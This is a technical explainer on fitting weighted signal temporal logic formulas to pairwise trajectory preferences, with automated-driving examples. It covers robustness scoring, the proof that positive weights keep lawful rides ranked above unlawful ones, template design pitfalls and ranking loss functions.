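# Fitting Weighted Signal Temporal Logic Formulas to Pairwise Trajectory Preferences

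## Signal temporal logic, robustness scores and weights

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as a car's speed or its distance from a pedestrian. Each recorded behaviour gets a robustness score, which is positive if the behaviour obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. The size of the score reflects how wide the margin is. Weighted STL multiplies parts of the score by positive weights. Since 2023, a group of control engineers centred on the University of Michigan has used these weights to represent personal preferences. They show a person pairs of behaviours, ask which in each pair is better, and then look for weights that make the scores rank each pair as the person did.

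Their usual example is driving. An automated car can lawfully approach a pedestrian crossing in many ways. It can brake early and creep forward or brake late, and it can stop completely or slow down just enough to let the pedestrian across. Passengers differ over which of these they prefer. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) cites survey work in which drivers tended to want an automated car to drive differently from the way they drive themselves, so copying owners' driving would often not give them the driving they want. Asking owners is better, but they sometimes prefer illegal behavior. For example, a driver may prefer a rolling stop to a full one at a stop sign. The designer therefore needs a score that ranks lawful approaches by the passenger's preferences and never ranks an unlawful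 approach above a lawful one. In weighted STL, the way the score is calculated guarantees the second property regardless of the preference data.

### Formulas and their robustness

A signal, or trajectory, lists the values of the relevant quantities at each time step of one behaviour. The smallest unit of a formula is a predicate, an inequality on the signal at a single time, written in STL as h(s(t)) ≥ 0. For example, "distance at least 2 m" becomes d(t) − 2 ≥ 0, where 2 is the predicate's threshold. Larger formulas combine predicates with "not", "and" and "or" (requirements joined by "and" are called conjuncts), and with temporal operators that range over an interval of time steps. "Always" requires something at every step of the interval, and "eventually" requires it at one step or more. "Until" links two requirements, the first of which must hold up to the moment when the second comes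 true. The pedestrian rule in the 2023 paper contains an "until". While somebody is on the crossing and the car is short of it, the car must stay short of it until the person has gone, and must keep below a speed limit.

A yes-or-no verdict on such a formula leaves out how strongly a trajectory satisfies or violates it. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), Donzé and Maler illustrated this with the inequality x ≤ c. A value slightly above c and a value far above c get the same verdict, although noise or rounding in the simulation could easily account for the first violation. Fainekos and Pappas had already measured how deep a behaviour lies inside the set of behaviours that satisfy the formula, or how far outside it. Donzé and Maler restated this measure as a recursion over the parts of the formula. The result is the robustness of the trajectory, written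 ρ here, and weighted STL builds on it.

| Formula | Holds at time t when | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| h(s(t)) ≥ 0 | the inequality is true at t | h(s(t)) |
| not φ | φ fails at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | both hold at t | min(ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t)) |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | at least one holds at t | max(ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t)) |
| always φ, from a to b | φ holds at every step from t+a to t+b | min of ρ(φ, t′) over those steps |
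| eventually φ, from a to b | φ holds at some step from t+a to t+b | max of ρ(φ, t′) over those steps |
| φ₁ until φ₂, from a to b | φ₂ holds at some step t′ from t+a to t+b, and φ₁ holds from t up to t′ | max over t′ of min(ρ(φ₂, t′), the smallest ρ(φ₁, ·) from t up to t′) |

"Always" is an "and" over time, so both use min, and "eventually" is an "or" over time, so both use max. A trajectory's score is the score of the whole formula at time 0.

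Suppose a crossing rule requires a vehicle to always keep at least 2 m from the pedestrian and always drive at 5 m/s or less. Approach A has distances of 9, 6, 5 and 5 m over four steps and speeds of 4, 2, 0 and 0 m/s. Its distance margins are 7, 4, 3 and 3, so the first "always" scores 3, the smallest margin. Its speed margins are 1, 3, 5 and 5, so the second scores 1. The conjunction takes the smaller of the two scores, which gives A a score of 1. Approach B has distances of 8, 5.5, 4 and 3.5 m and speeds of 3, 2, 1 and 0 m/s. Its two conjuncts score 1.5 and 2, so B scores 1.5. Both approaches satisfy the rule, and plain robustness ranks B higher.

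The size of the robustness score is also meaningful, at least when predicates compare single readings with constants. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) states a theorem that if a trajectory satisfies a formula with robustness ρ, every other trajectory that stays within a distance smaller than ρ of it at every time also satisfies the formula. Approach B would therefore still satisfy the formula if each of its readings were off by less than 1.5. But 1.5 is a poor measure of how much a passenger enjoys the ride, because the min treats one metre as equivalent to one metre per second without evidence that the passenger weighs them equally.

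### Weights on conjuncts and time steps

Suppose the passenger prefers A. The papers that fit STL to preferences handle this by attaching a positive weight to each conjunct or alternative, and to each time step in the interval of a temporal operator. Writing r for the weighted robustness, the rules become:

- "and" over n conjuncts: the min over i of wᵢ · r(φᵢ, t);
- "or" over n alternatives: the max over i of wᵢ · r(φᵢ, t);
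- "always" from a to b: the min over the steps k from a to b of wₖ · r(φ, t+k);
- "eventually" from a to b: the max over the same steps of wₖ · r(φ, t+k).

Predicates and "not" have no weights. "Until" has two weights for each candidate step t′, one on the score of φ₂ at t′ and one on the smallest score of φ₁ up to then. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) give the most recent statement of this multiplicative rule in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, and note that setting every weight to one gives plain STL.

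In the crossing example, a weight of 1 on distance and 3 on speed reverses the order of the two approaches. Approach A now scores min(1 × 3, 3 × 1) = 3 and approach B scores min(1 × 1.5, 3 × 2) = 1.5. The weights don't change the rule or which approaches obey it.

Weights on time steps can similarly express preferences about timing. *Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) considers the requirement that a signal become positive at some step from 0 to 5. The signals 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 both have plain robustness 1, although a user in a hurry would favour the first. With weights of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the six steps, the multiplicative rule scores the early signal 5 and the late one 1. It also scores 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 at 5, because the max still takes the score from a single step, the one with the largest product.

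A nested formula can use both kinds of weight. Karagulle and colleagues give an example with a two-component signal over four time steps, s₁ = (1, −1, −2, −2) and s₂ = (1, 1, 1, 2), and the formula "eventually, −s₁ ≥ 0 and s₂ ≥ 0". They give the conjuncts weights of 1 and 2, and the time steps weights of 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2.

| Step | −s₁ | s₂ | Plain "and" | Weighted "and" | Step weight | Product |
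|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | min(−1, 2) = −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | min(1, 2) = 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | min(2, 2) = 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | min(2, 4) = 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

"Eventually" takes the largest entry, so the plain robustness is 2, from step 3, and the weighted robustness is 6, from step 2. Weighting preserves the sign of the robustness, but the 6 is no longer a safety margin. If every reading of s₂ fell by 3, the component would become −2, −2, −2, −1 and the formula would fail, although 3 is well under 6.

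### The original definition of 2020

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta introduced weighted STL for a different purpose. In their motivating example, a car on a two-lane road must reach a goal within seven steps, avoid a blocked area and stay in its lane, but no trajectory does all three. One route drives through the blocked area and another leaves the lane, and the weights determine which violation is less serious. If avoiding the blocked area has the larger weight, the route that leaves the lane gets the higher (less negative) score and is chosen.

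Their definition is correspondingly more general than the multiplicative rule. It allows any way of combining the scores of subformulas that keeps the right sign, and they work out two instances. One is an averaging score, which they use for the blocked road. It is a weighted geometric mean of the conjuncts' scores when all of them are positive, and a weighted sum of the negative scores otherwise. Because every time step enters the mean, this score can distinguish the signal that is positive once from the signal that is positive three times.

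The other instance generalises the min-and-max robustness, and is the one to set beside the multiplicative rule. It first divides each weight by the sum of the weights, so that the normalised weights w̄ᵢ add up to one. A conjunction then scores

min over i of ((½ − w̄ᵢ) · sign(rᵢ) + ½) · rᵢ.

The bracket equals 1 − w̄ᵢ when a conjunct holds (rᵢ is positive) and w̄ᵢ when it fails. Its purpose is to let the most important conjunct dominate in both cases. When all the conjuncts hold by the same margin, the one with the largest weight has the smallest multiplier, so it sets the min, and a controller has to improve that conjunct first to raise the score. When all fail by the same margin, the conjunct with the largest weight has the most negative product, so it again sets the score.

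Mehdipour and colleagues illustrate this with two conjuncts. The signal must stay at or above 1 from step 1 to step 6 (weight 4), and at or below 3 from step 2 to step 5 (weight 2). The normalised weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The table lists their scores for four trajectories beside the scores from the multiplicative rule with the raw weights 4 and 2.

| Trajectory | Score of "at least 1" | Score of "at most 3" | 2020 rule | Multiplicative rule |
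|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys both | 0.25 | 0.25 | min(0.083, 0.167) = 0.083 | min(1, 0.5) = 0.5 |
| Breaks both | −0.25 | −0.25 | min(−0.167, −0.083) = −0.167 | min(−1, −0.5) = −1 |
| Breaks only "at least 1" | −0.5 | positive | −0.333 | −2 |
| Breaks only "at most 3" | positive | −0.75 | −0.25 | −1.5 |

Both rules rate the third trajectory as worse than the fourth, even though the fourth strays further, because the third breaks the conjunct with the larger weight. The last column is exactly six times the one before it. For failing trajectories, the rules are equivalent up to that constant, since both multiply a failing conjunct by its weight. In the first row, the same ratio appears only because there are two conjuncts with equal margins and one minus 2/3 equals the other conjunct's weight. The score there comes from "at least 1" under the 2020 rule and from "at most 3" under the multiplicative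 rule.

With identical weights, the two rules can rank trajectories in opposite orders when the margins are unequal. Suppose two trajectories satisfy both bounds. The first clears the floor of 1 by 0.5 and the ceiling of 3 by 0.25, and the second clears the floor by 0.25 and the ceiling by 0.5. The 2020 rule scores the first 0.167 and the second 0.083, while the multiplicative rule scores them 0.5 and 1. Weights chosen for one rule therefore cannot simply be reused in the other. Reading a large weight as "important" is correct for the 2020 rule but can be badly wrong for the multiplicative one.

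For "or", the discrepancy disappears among lawful trajectories. The 2020 rule derives disjunction from conjunction by negating the inputs and the result. This swaps the two multipliers, so an alternative that holds is multiplied by w̄ᵢ. In another example from the 2020 paper, two alternatives have weights of 10 and 1. A trajectory that meets the first by a margin of 0.5 scores 0.45, and one that meets the second by the same margin scores 0.045. The multiplicative rule gives 5 and 0.5, which is the same ratio.

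Two further differences matter for fitting. Under the normalised formula, equal weights do not return plain robustness. With two conjuncts, they halve the score, which is what Mehdipour and colleagues mean when they say this robustness is not idempotent. More importantly, normalisation limits how the weights can affect the scores of lawful trajectories when there are three or more conjuncts. The multipliers 1 − w̄ᵢ are all below one, and with three conjuncts they add up to two, so each must be smaller than the sum of the other two. The multiplicative rule allows any three positive multipliers, which is useful for reproducing someone else's ranking of lawful trajectories.

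### Why no weights can favour a violation

A robustness score is sound if a positive score implies that the trajectory satisfies the formula and a negative score implies that it violates the formula. Plain robustness is sound, and Karagulle and colleagues prove that multiplicative weights preserve soundness, adapting a theorem from the 2020 paper. Their result is slightly stronger than soundness. For every trajectory, formula and choice of positive weights, the weighted robustness r and the plain robustness ρ are both positive, both negative or both zero.

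The proof climbs the formula from its predicates upward.

1. At a predicate, r and ρ are the same number.
2. "Not" reverses the sign of both, so if they agreed before they agree after.
3. Take "and", and assume that r and ρ already agree in sign for every conjunct. Multiplying a number by a positive weight leaves its sign alone. If every conjunct's score is positive, every product wᵢ · rᵢ is positive and so is the smallest of them. If some conjunct's score is negative, its product is negative and so is the min. If none is negative and at least one is zero, the min is zero. In each case the sign of the weighted min depends only on the signs of the conjuncts' scores, and those are the same with and without weights.
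4. "Or" follows by the mirror-image argument for max. "Always" and "eventually" are a min and a max over finitely many time steps, and "until" is a max of mins, so the same steps cover them.

A trajectory that violates the formula has robustness of at most zero, and one that satisfies it has robustness of at least zero. Positive weights do not change the sign of the robustness, so these bounds hold for every choice of positive weights. This gives the ranking guarantee that a violating trajectory never scores higher than a satisfying one.

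Suppose the crossing example also has an approach C, in which the car passes 1.5 m from the pedestrian at 1 m/s. Its distance conjunct scores −0.5 and its speed conjunct scores 4. Even with a distance weight as small as 0.001, C scores −0.0005, while approach A still has a positive score under the same weights. If the passenger tells the system that C is better than A, no weights reproduce that answer, and the fitting procedure has to leave it unmatched. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, describe the same property by saying that the meaning of safety does not depend on the learned weights. The protection does not cover dangers that the formula omits, because they do not lower a trajectory's score.

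The argument also covers the 2020 rule, because w̄ᵢ and 1 − w̄ᵢ are both positive whenever the operator has at least two operands. With a single operand, the normalised weight would be one, so the score of a satisfied requirement would be multiplied by zero and lose its sign.

Zero is the only score that doesn't show whether a trajectory satisfies the formula. At x = 0, the predicate x ≥ 0 holds and its negation fails, but both score zero. A violating trajectory can therefore tie with a satisfying one, though it can never score higher. Weights can't break ties at zero, since any multiple of zero is zero. This matters in practice for rules that contain an equality, such as "come to a full stop". A speed of exactly zero is written as the conjunction of v ≥ 0 and −v ≥ 0, whose robustness is never above zero. Every lawful stop therefore gets the same score unless the formula is rewritten.

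### From chosen weights to fitted weights

Mehdipour and colleagues assumed that the user knows the weights. In their main demonstration, a simulated vehicle has to visit region A or region B within ten steps, then reach region C by step 20, while avoiding an unsafe square and staying inside a boundary. The layout is symmetrical, so A and B are equally convenient. They set the weights on the two alternatives to 2/3 and 1/3 by hand, and the trajectory that maximised the weighted score (less a control cost) went through A. When they swapped the weights, it went through B. Setting weights by hand is sensible for an engineer who already has a priority in mind and wants the controller to respect it. They left the systematic design of weights, by learning, to future work.

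Karagulle and colleagues point out that end users, such as passengers, find it hard to interpret weights or to express what they like in temporal logic, so the weights have to be inferred for them. An "always" over a hundred time steps has a hundred weights, and few people have an opinion about the relative importance of step 41 and step 42. Even the direction of a weight's effect depends on where it sits in the formula. *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. If a car has to satisfy both φ₁ and φ₂, and their scores are equal, the one with the smaller weight determines the total score. If the car has to avoid φ₃ and φ₄ holding together, and their scores are equal, the one with the larger weight determines it.

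Most people can say which of two rides they preferred, so the engineer writes the rule and fixes its structure but leaves the weights blank. The papers call this template parametric weighted STL (PWSTL). A weight valuation is one choice of numbers for all the blanks. Karagulle and colleagues assume that everybody follows the same traffic rules and that each user has, perhaps without being aware of it, a weight valuation under which the rides they like better score higher. Fitting is the attempt to recover that valuation from the user's answers. The soundness proof does not establish the assumption that such a valuation exists, because it covers only the boundary between lawful and unlawful trajectories and not the order within the lawful ones.

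## Writing the formula whose weights will be fitted

Fitting starts from a template. The engineer who writes it decides which trajectories count as lawful and which features of a lawful trajectory can affect its score. Passengers' answers cannot change either decision later. Four published driving templates illustrate these choices. Karagulle and colleagues wrote two for their 2023 study, one for a stop sign and one for a pedestrian crossing. In 2024, Karagulle and colleagues added a new crossing template and one for overtaking on a highway.

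The formulas use □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually", ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not", U for "until" and ⇒ for "if … then", which is short for "either the condition fails or the consequence holds". The symbol □₂ means "always" over only the current time step and the next one.

| Scene | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign (2023) | ◇□(x − S ≥ 0 ∧ v = 0) ∧ □(v ≥ 0) | At some point the car comes to rest on the correct side of the sign and stays at rest. It never reverses. |
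| Crossing (2023) | □((p ∧ x − C ≤ 0) ⇒ (((x − C ≤ 0) U ¬p) ∧ v ≤ L)) | Whenever a pedestrian is present and the car is short of the crossing, the car stays short of it until the pedestrian has gone, and keeps to the speed limit L. |
| Crossing (2024) | (□(d ≥ 2) ∧ ◇□₂(v = 0)) ∧ □(a ≤ 10 ∧ j ≤ 30) | The car keeps at least 2 m from the pedestrian, stands still for two consecutive steps at some point, and stays within limits on acceleration a and jerk j (the rate at which acceleration changes). |
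| Overtaking (2024) | □(d ≥ 2) ∧ (□(lat ≥ 0) ∧ □(long ≥ 0) ∧ □(u ≥ 0)) | The car keeps at least 2 m from the car it passes. The sideways gap, the lengthwise gap and the relative speed u never become negative. |

Here x is the car's position, v is its speed, and S and C are the positions of the stop sign and the crossing. In the 2023 crossing formula, x increases as the car drives forward, so x − C ≤ 0 means the car is short of the crossing. By the same convention, x − S ≥ 0 in the stop-sign formula would put the car at or beyond the sign, although the traffic rule is to stop before it. The stop-sign formula is right if x stands for the distance still to go. Otherwise the engineer has to reverse the inequality, because weights could not correct the error.

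### Mandatory rules and extra clauses

The two crossing templates differ in whether a full stop is a rule or a preference. In the 2023 version a full stop is optional, so passengers can express a preference for or against one. The 2024 version requires a full stop, so a smooth approach that slows without stopping is a violation no matter how many passengers like it.

The 2024 templates also contain clauses that exclude almost no trajectories. The acceleration limit of 10 m/s² is about that of free fall, and Karagulle and colleagues describe the comfort limits as trivially true for any vehicle that behaves reasonably. They included these limits to give the fit more weights to adjust. The last three clauses of the overtaking template have the same purpose, since every safely completed overtaking satisfies them.

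A clause that is always true can still separate two rides, because its margin enters the score. Suppose two cars both pass the pedestrian at a minimum distance of 5 m, and their accelerations peak at 2 and 6 m/s². With one weight per clause, the cars tie on the distance rule alone, since both have a margin of 3. The acceleration limit adds margins of 8 and 4. If its weight is 0.25 and the distance weight is 1, the scores become min(3, 2) = 2 and min(3, 1) = 1, so the gentler car ranks first.

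No positive weights put the harsher car first in this example. Scores consist of mins, maxes and multiplication by positive numbers, so a larger margin on a predicate can never lower the score. The weights therefore determine how much each clause matters, but not which direction it favors. For a passenger who enjoys brisk acceleration, the engineer would have to add a clause whose margin grows with acceleration. Because the overtaking template includes the clause u ≥ 0, a faster pass never scores lower, other things being equal. The limit a ≤ 10 may unintentionally favor harder braking, which widens the margin if braking counts as negative acceleration.

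In a 2025 paper, Karagulle and colleagues built a whole template from such loose limits to rank Formula 1 drivers by their race data. Its clauses include a grid position of at most 20, lap times of at most 150 seconds and pit stops of at most 30 seconds. An ordinary race satisfies all of these, so the ranking comes from the margins by which it satisfies them.

### Units and scaling

A min compares a margin of 3 m with a margin of 8 m/s² as plain numbers. The driving templates use raw units and leave the conversion to the weights. This can work in principle if each clause has its own free weight, because dividing a clause's margins by 1,000 and multiplying its weight by 1,000 leaves every score unchanged. But the search has to find the right weight. The 2023 method draws weights uniformly between 0 and 1, and the chance that one such weight is at most a thousandth of another is about 1 in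 2,000.

For the Formula 1 data, which mix seconds, race positions and fractions of laps, Karagulle and colleagues rescaled every signal and threshold to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the smallest value in the data and dividing by the range. If lap times run from 80 to 180 seconds, a 90-second lap is 60 seconds under the 150-second limit, and this margin becomes 0.6. A car that starts fifth satisfies "position at most 20" by 15 places out of a range of 19, which becomes 0.79. Because the range is positive, rescaling doesn't change the sign of the margin, so lawful trajectories remain lawful.

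The drawback is that the scale now depends on the data. Karagulle and colleagues rescaled each year's race separately, so a margin of one second counts for more in a year with a narrow spread of lap times, and one unusually slow lap shrinks all the other margins. The robot navigation template in the same paper avoids the problem because all its predicates compare positions in a plane.

### Counting the free weights

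By default the papers leave every weight free, but an engineer may fix some as constants. The most important choice is whether each time step gets its own free weight. The table lists the number of weights in the 2024 crossing template for a 100-step recording, counting v = 0 as a single predicate.

| Part of the formula | Weights on conjuncts | Weights on time steps |
|---|---|---|
| "And" between the traffic rules and the comfort limits | 2 | – |
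| "And" between the distance rule and the stop rule | 2 | – |
| Always d ≥ 2 | – | 100 |
| Eventually v = 0 for two steps | – | 99 + 2 |
| Always a ≤ 10 and j ≤ 30 | 2 | 100 |
| Total | 6 | 301 |

Fixing all the time-step weights at one leaves six weights to fit, compared with 307 if all of them are free. Six weights can make jerk matter more than distance, but they can't make the last second of the approach matter more than the first. With 307 weights, fifty answers from a person provide only fifty yes-or-no facts, and the search procedure has to settle the rest more or less arbitrarily. An "until" operator adds even more weights. The one in the 2023 crossing template would have 200 of its own over 100 steps.

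The way a rule is written also changes the number of weights. "Always (a ≤ 10 and j ≤ 30)" has the same meaning and plain robustness as "always a ≤ 10, and always j ≤ 30". In the first, shared version, acceleration and jerk use the same set of 100 step weights, while in the second, split version, each has its own set. Karagulle and colleagues analyse this difference in their 2026 paper using base weights. A predicate's base weight at a time step is the product of all the weights on the path from the top of the formula down to that predicate. In the shared version, the ratio between the base weights of jerk and acceleration is the same at every step, so no valuation can emphasise jerk early in the approach and acceleration late, as the split version allows. Repeating a whole subformula can also add ranking power without changing the rule's meaning.

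### Rules that contain an equality

Two of the four templates require v = 0, an equality whose robustness is never above zero. Inside an "and", this equality caps the whole score at zero, so a car that stops with 4 m to spare on its distance rule ties with one that stops with 1 m to spare. In *A Preference Learning Approach to Develop Safe and Personalizable Autonomous Vehicles*, an earlier draft of the 2023 paper, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues call the other conjuncts "shadowed" because their weights no longer appear in the score.

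To fix this, the engineer adds a signal b that equals plus infinity at each step where v = 0 and minus infinity at every other step, then replaces the predicate v = 0 with b. Positive weights don't change infinite values. While the car is stopped, the min depends only on the other conjuncts, so the two cars in the example now score 4 and 1. A car that never stops scores minus infinity.

Boolean signals work the same way. In the 2023 crossing template, p is plus infinity while a pedestrian is present and minus infinity otherwise. At a step with no pedestrian, the condition of the "if … then" fails by an infinite margin, so the implication scores plus infinity and the step does not affect the outer "always".

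The repair discards information about the stop. A car that rolls past the sign at walking pace and one that passes it at full speed both score minus infinity, so the score no longer shows which came closer to obeying. In the 2024 crossing template, the stop rule scores plus infinity whether the car stops early or late. The 101 step weights in that part of the formula and the conjunct weight above them then have no effect, which leaves 205 of the 307 weights. In the stop-sign template, the score still depends on when the car stops, because b is in the same bracket as the position. The bracket has a finite value once the car has stopped, and the weights of the "eventually" still act on it.

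The stop-sign template needs a second change besides replacing v = 0, because a standing car also scores zero on "always v ≥ 0", which caps the total again. The engineer has to turn that clause into a Boolean signal too, or drop it if none of the trajectories reverses. The same problem arises with any threshold that a signal exactly meets during ordinary driving. For example, if a car starts overtaking from exactly behind another, the sideways gap is zero at the first step, and □(lat ≥ 0) holds the whole score at zero.

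According to the earlier draft, the repair works only over "and" and "always". An "or" takes the maximum, so if either side is plus infinity, the result is too. Under a rule such as "stop, or keep 5 m away", all rides with a stop would tie at plus infinity, whatever their distances.

### What the safety guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to the formula as written, and the published templates omit some rules of their own scenes. The 2024 paper mentions a speed limit in its overtaking scene, but the template has no clause for it, and the clause on relative speed favours the faster car. The same paper's crossing scene requires the car to stop before the sign. The formula requires a stop but doesn't specify where, so a car that stops beyond the sign can still satisfy it.

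However, extra clauses become as binding as the traffic rules. Suppose two cars both stop at some point. One passes the pedestrian at 1.9 m after braking gently, while the other stays 3 m away but reaches a jerk of 35 m/s³. With equal weights, the first scores −0.1 and the second −5, so the car that came too close ranks higher. Both violate the formula, and the guarantee doesn't determine how violations rank against each other. A weight of 0.01 on jerk would reverse the order, but it would also make jerk the clause most likely to set the score of lawful rides. Similarly, the clause u ≥ 0 in the overtaking template makes it a violation to abandon the manoeuvre and drop back.

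Weights can't correct a wrong threshold. If the safe distance is 3 m, a template with a threshold of 2 m will accept a pass at 2.5 m whatever the weights. Methods that adjust thresholds during the fit move the legal boundary. The score also depends on the recorded signal, not directly on what the car did. In the 2024 study, one participant's fitted formula ranked a trajectory fourth of 17. After Karagulle and colleagues added a little random noise, the trajectory violated the formula and fell to last place. They count this sensitivity as an advantage, and it is one if the disturbance is in the car's motion. If it is in the sensor, a lawful ride is ranked last by mistake, and an error in the other direction can make a violation look lawful. The Boolean repair is especially sensitive because a recorded speed of 0.001 m/s is not zero, so in practice the engineer must also choose a tolerance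 threshold.

The guarantee is weaker at a score of exactly zero, where a lawful and an unlawful trajectory can tie. The unrepaired stop-sign formula still ranks full stops above rolling stops, because full stops score zero and rolling stops score below zero.

No choice of weights can reproduce a preference for a rolling stop over a full one. Participants in both driving studies compared only trajectories that satisfied the formula, so they never faced that choice. For a driver who prefers rolling stops, the method can therefore learn only which full stop the driver dislikes least.

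### Who writes the formula

In the 2025 paper, Karagulle and colleagues say the method's use is limited mainly because it requires domain knowledge and expertise in temporal logic. They think its interpretability makes up for this, and suggest that language models might translate plain descriptions into STL.

One way to avoid hand-written formulas is to learn the goals themselves from comparisons. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, do this for behaviours that consist of discrete events, such as the order in which a garden robot pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Their algorithm builds a finite automaton with ranked states, and the rank of the state in which a behaviour ends gives its place in the person's order. No rule is mandatory, so the ranking of even a dangerous behaviour depends only on the person's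 answers. Rahmani and Fu also prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether an automaton of a given size fits a set of comparisons.

A language model that translates requirements into a formula keeps the mandatory rules if it translates them correctly. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call separate tools for arithmetic, durations and units before it assembles a formula, so that "10,000 ft" becomes 3,048 m and "half an hour" becomes 1,800 seconds. Human checkers judged 53% of its formulas correct on a sample of 100 English requirements, the same as for Claude Opus 4.7. On about 200 requirements that people wrote without the benchmark's templates, 54% of its formulas matched the reference, compared with 53% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4. A simpler variant of the model matched 81% on an older benchmark that needs no arithmetic or conversions.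 The general-purpose models often invented operators, mishandled conversions or attached a limit to the wrong signal.

Models newer than those of spring 2026 may well do better, but an expert would still have to check each draft, because a wrongly converted threshold becomes part of the rule that the guarantee enforces. The checkers in this study also accepted any logically equivalent formula. That standard is right for deciding whether a car obeyed a rule, but it is too lenient for fitting because it would treat the shared and split versions of the comfort clause as interchangeable, although they have different weights and can produce different rankings.

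## Turning comparisons into an optimisation problem

A finished template leaves only its weights unknown, and the evidence about them is a list of answers. Each answer picks a preferred trajectory s⁺ over a non-preferred trajectory s⁻. In their 2023 study, Karagulle and colleagues state the fit as a feasibility problem. Given N preference pairs, find positive weights w such that

r(s⁺, w) > r(s⁻, w) for every pair,

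where r is the weighted robustness.

Often no weights satisfy all N inequalities. The person may contradict an earlier answer, prefer a trajectory that violates the formula to one that satisfies it, or have a consistent order that the template cannot produce. Karagulle and colleagues therefore look for weights that satisfy as many of the inequalities as possible. If some weights satisfy all N, the solution to this relaxed problem does too. The number satisfied divided by N is the fraction of the person's answers that the weights reproduce.

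The same objective also works when people rank a whole set of trajectories. Karagulle and colleagues (2025) turn a ranking of P items into one preference pair for every two items, with the higher-ranked item preferred. This produces P(P − 1)/2 pairs, so a finishing order of 20 racing drivers gives 190.

The 19 neighbouring pairs would be enough to state the feasibility problem, since the other inequalities follow from them, but counting errors on those pairs alone is a poor measure of fit. If the fitted score puts the last driver first and keeps everyone else in order, only one neighbouring pair is wrong, the same as when two neighbours swap places. Over all 190 pairs, the misplaced driver produces 19 errors and the swap produces one.

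### A running example with three trajectories

In a template with two conjuncts, weighted w₁ and w₂, a trajectory with margins (a, b) scores min(w₁·a, w₂·b). Dividing every score by w₁ changes no ranking, so only the ratio k = w₂/w₁ matters. For example, if three lawful trajectories have margins A = (4, 1), B = (2, 2) and C = (1, 5), then after the division A scores min(4, k), B scores min(2, 2k) and C scores min(1, 5k).

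- A beats B exactly when k > 2. For k of at least 1, B scores 2, and A exceeds that only when k is above 2. For smaller k, B scores 2k and A scores k.
- A beats C exactly when k > 1. Above 1, C scores 1 and A scores more. Below 1, A scores k, and both 1 and 5k are larger.
- B beats C exactly when k > 0.5. Above 0.5, B scores more than 1, which is the most C can score. Below 0.5, B scores 2k, and both 1 and 5k are larger.

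These three thresholds divide the possible values of k into four ranges.

| Range of k | Example | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 2 | k = 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A, B, C |
| 1 to 2 | k = 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | B, A, C |
| 0.5 to 1 | k = 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 | B, C, A |
| below 0.5 | k = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | C, B, A |

At the thresholds themselves, two trajectories tie.

No value of k produces the two of the six possible rankings that put B last, because ranking B below A requires k above 2 and ranking B below C requires k below 0.5. A person can consistently like A best, then C, then B, but no weights fit all three of their answers. Under the count objective, the best choice is k above 2, which gets two of the three pairs right and gives the ranking A, B, C. A later section covers the general theory of rankings that no weights can produce.

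### Three ways to penalise a wrong order

The papers use three objectives, all of which depend on the gap Δ = r(s⁺) − r(s⁻), which is positive when the weights rank the two trajectories as the person did.

- The count objective charges 1 for a pair with Δ ≤ 0 and nothing otherwise.
- The shifted logistic loss charges 1/(1 + exp(M(Δ − ε))), with a large M and a small ε. The 2023 study uses it for gradient descent, because the count changes only in jumps and gives no slope to follow. M has to be large for the curve to resemble the count, a point that *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) also makes about sigmoid losses in classification.
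- The Bradley–Terry model treats each answer as a random choice. The probability that the person picks s⁺ is exp(r(s⁺)) / (exp(r(s⁺)) + exp(r(s⁻))), which equals 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)). Maximising the probability of all the answers means minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(−Δ)).

Karagulle and colleagues (2024) put weighted robustness into the Bradley–Terry model in this way. The 2023 study used the Bradley–Terry model only as a baseline, with a linear score over features of the signal. The table gives the loss for one pair at several gaps, with M = 100 and ε = 0.01.

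| Gap Δ | Count | Shifted logistic | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.05 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The error count includes ties because its inequality is strict. In the logistic loss, a tie would add exactly half an error without the shift ε. With the shift, the amount approaches one full error as M grows. Under Bradley–Terry, each answer to a tied comparison has probability one half.

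None of the three accounts for a person who finds two rides equally good. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) extends the choice model with a third answer, "About Equal". Users in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) found questions with that option slightly easier than marking a preference on a scale. An engineer who offers this option here would have to add a term that favours small gaps for pairs marked equal, or leave those pairs out.

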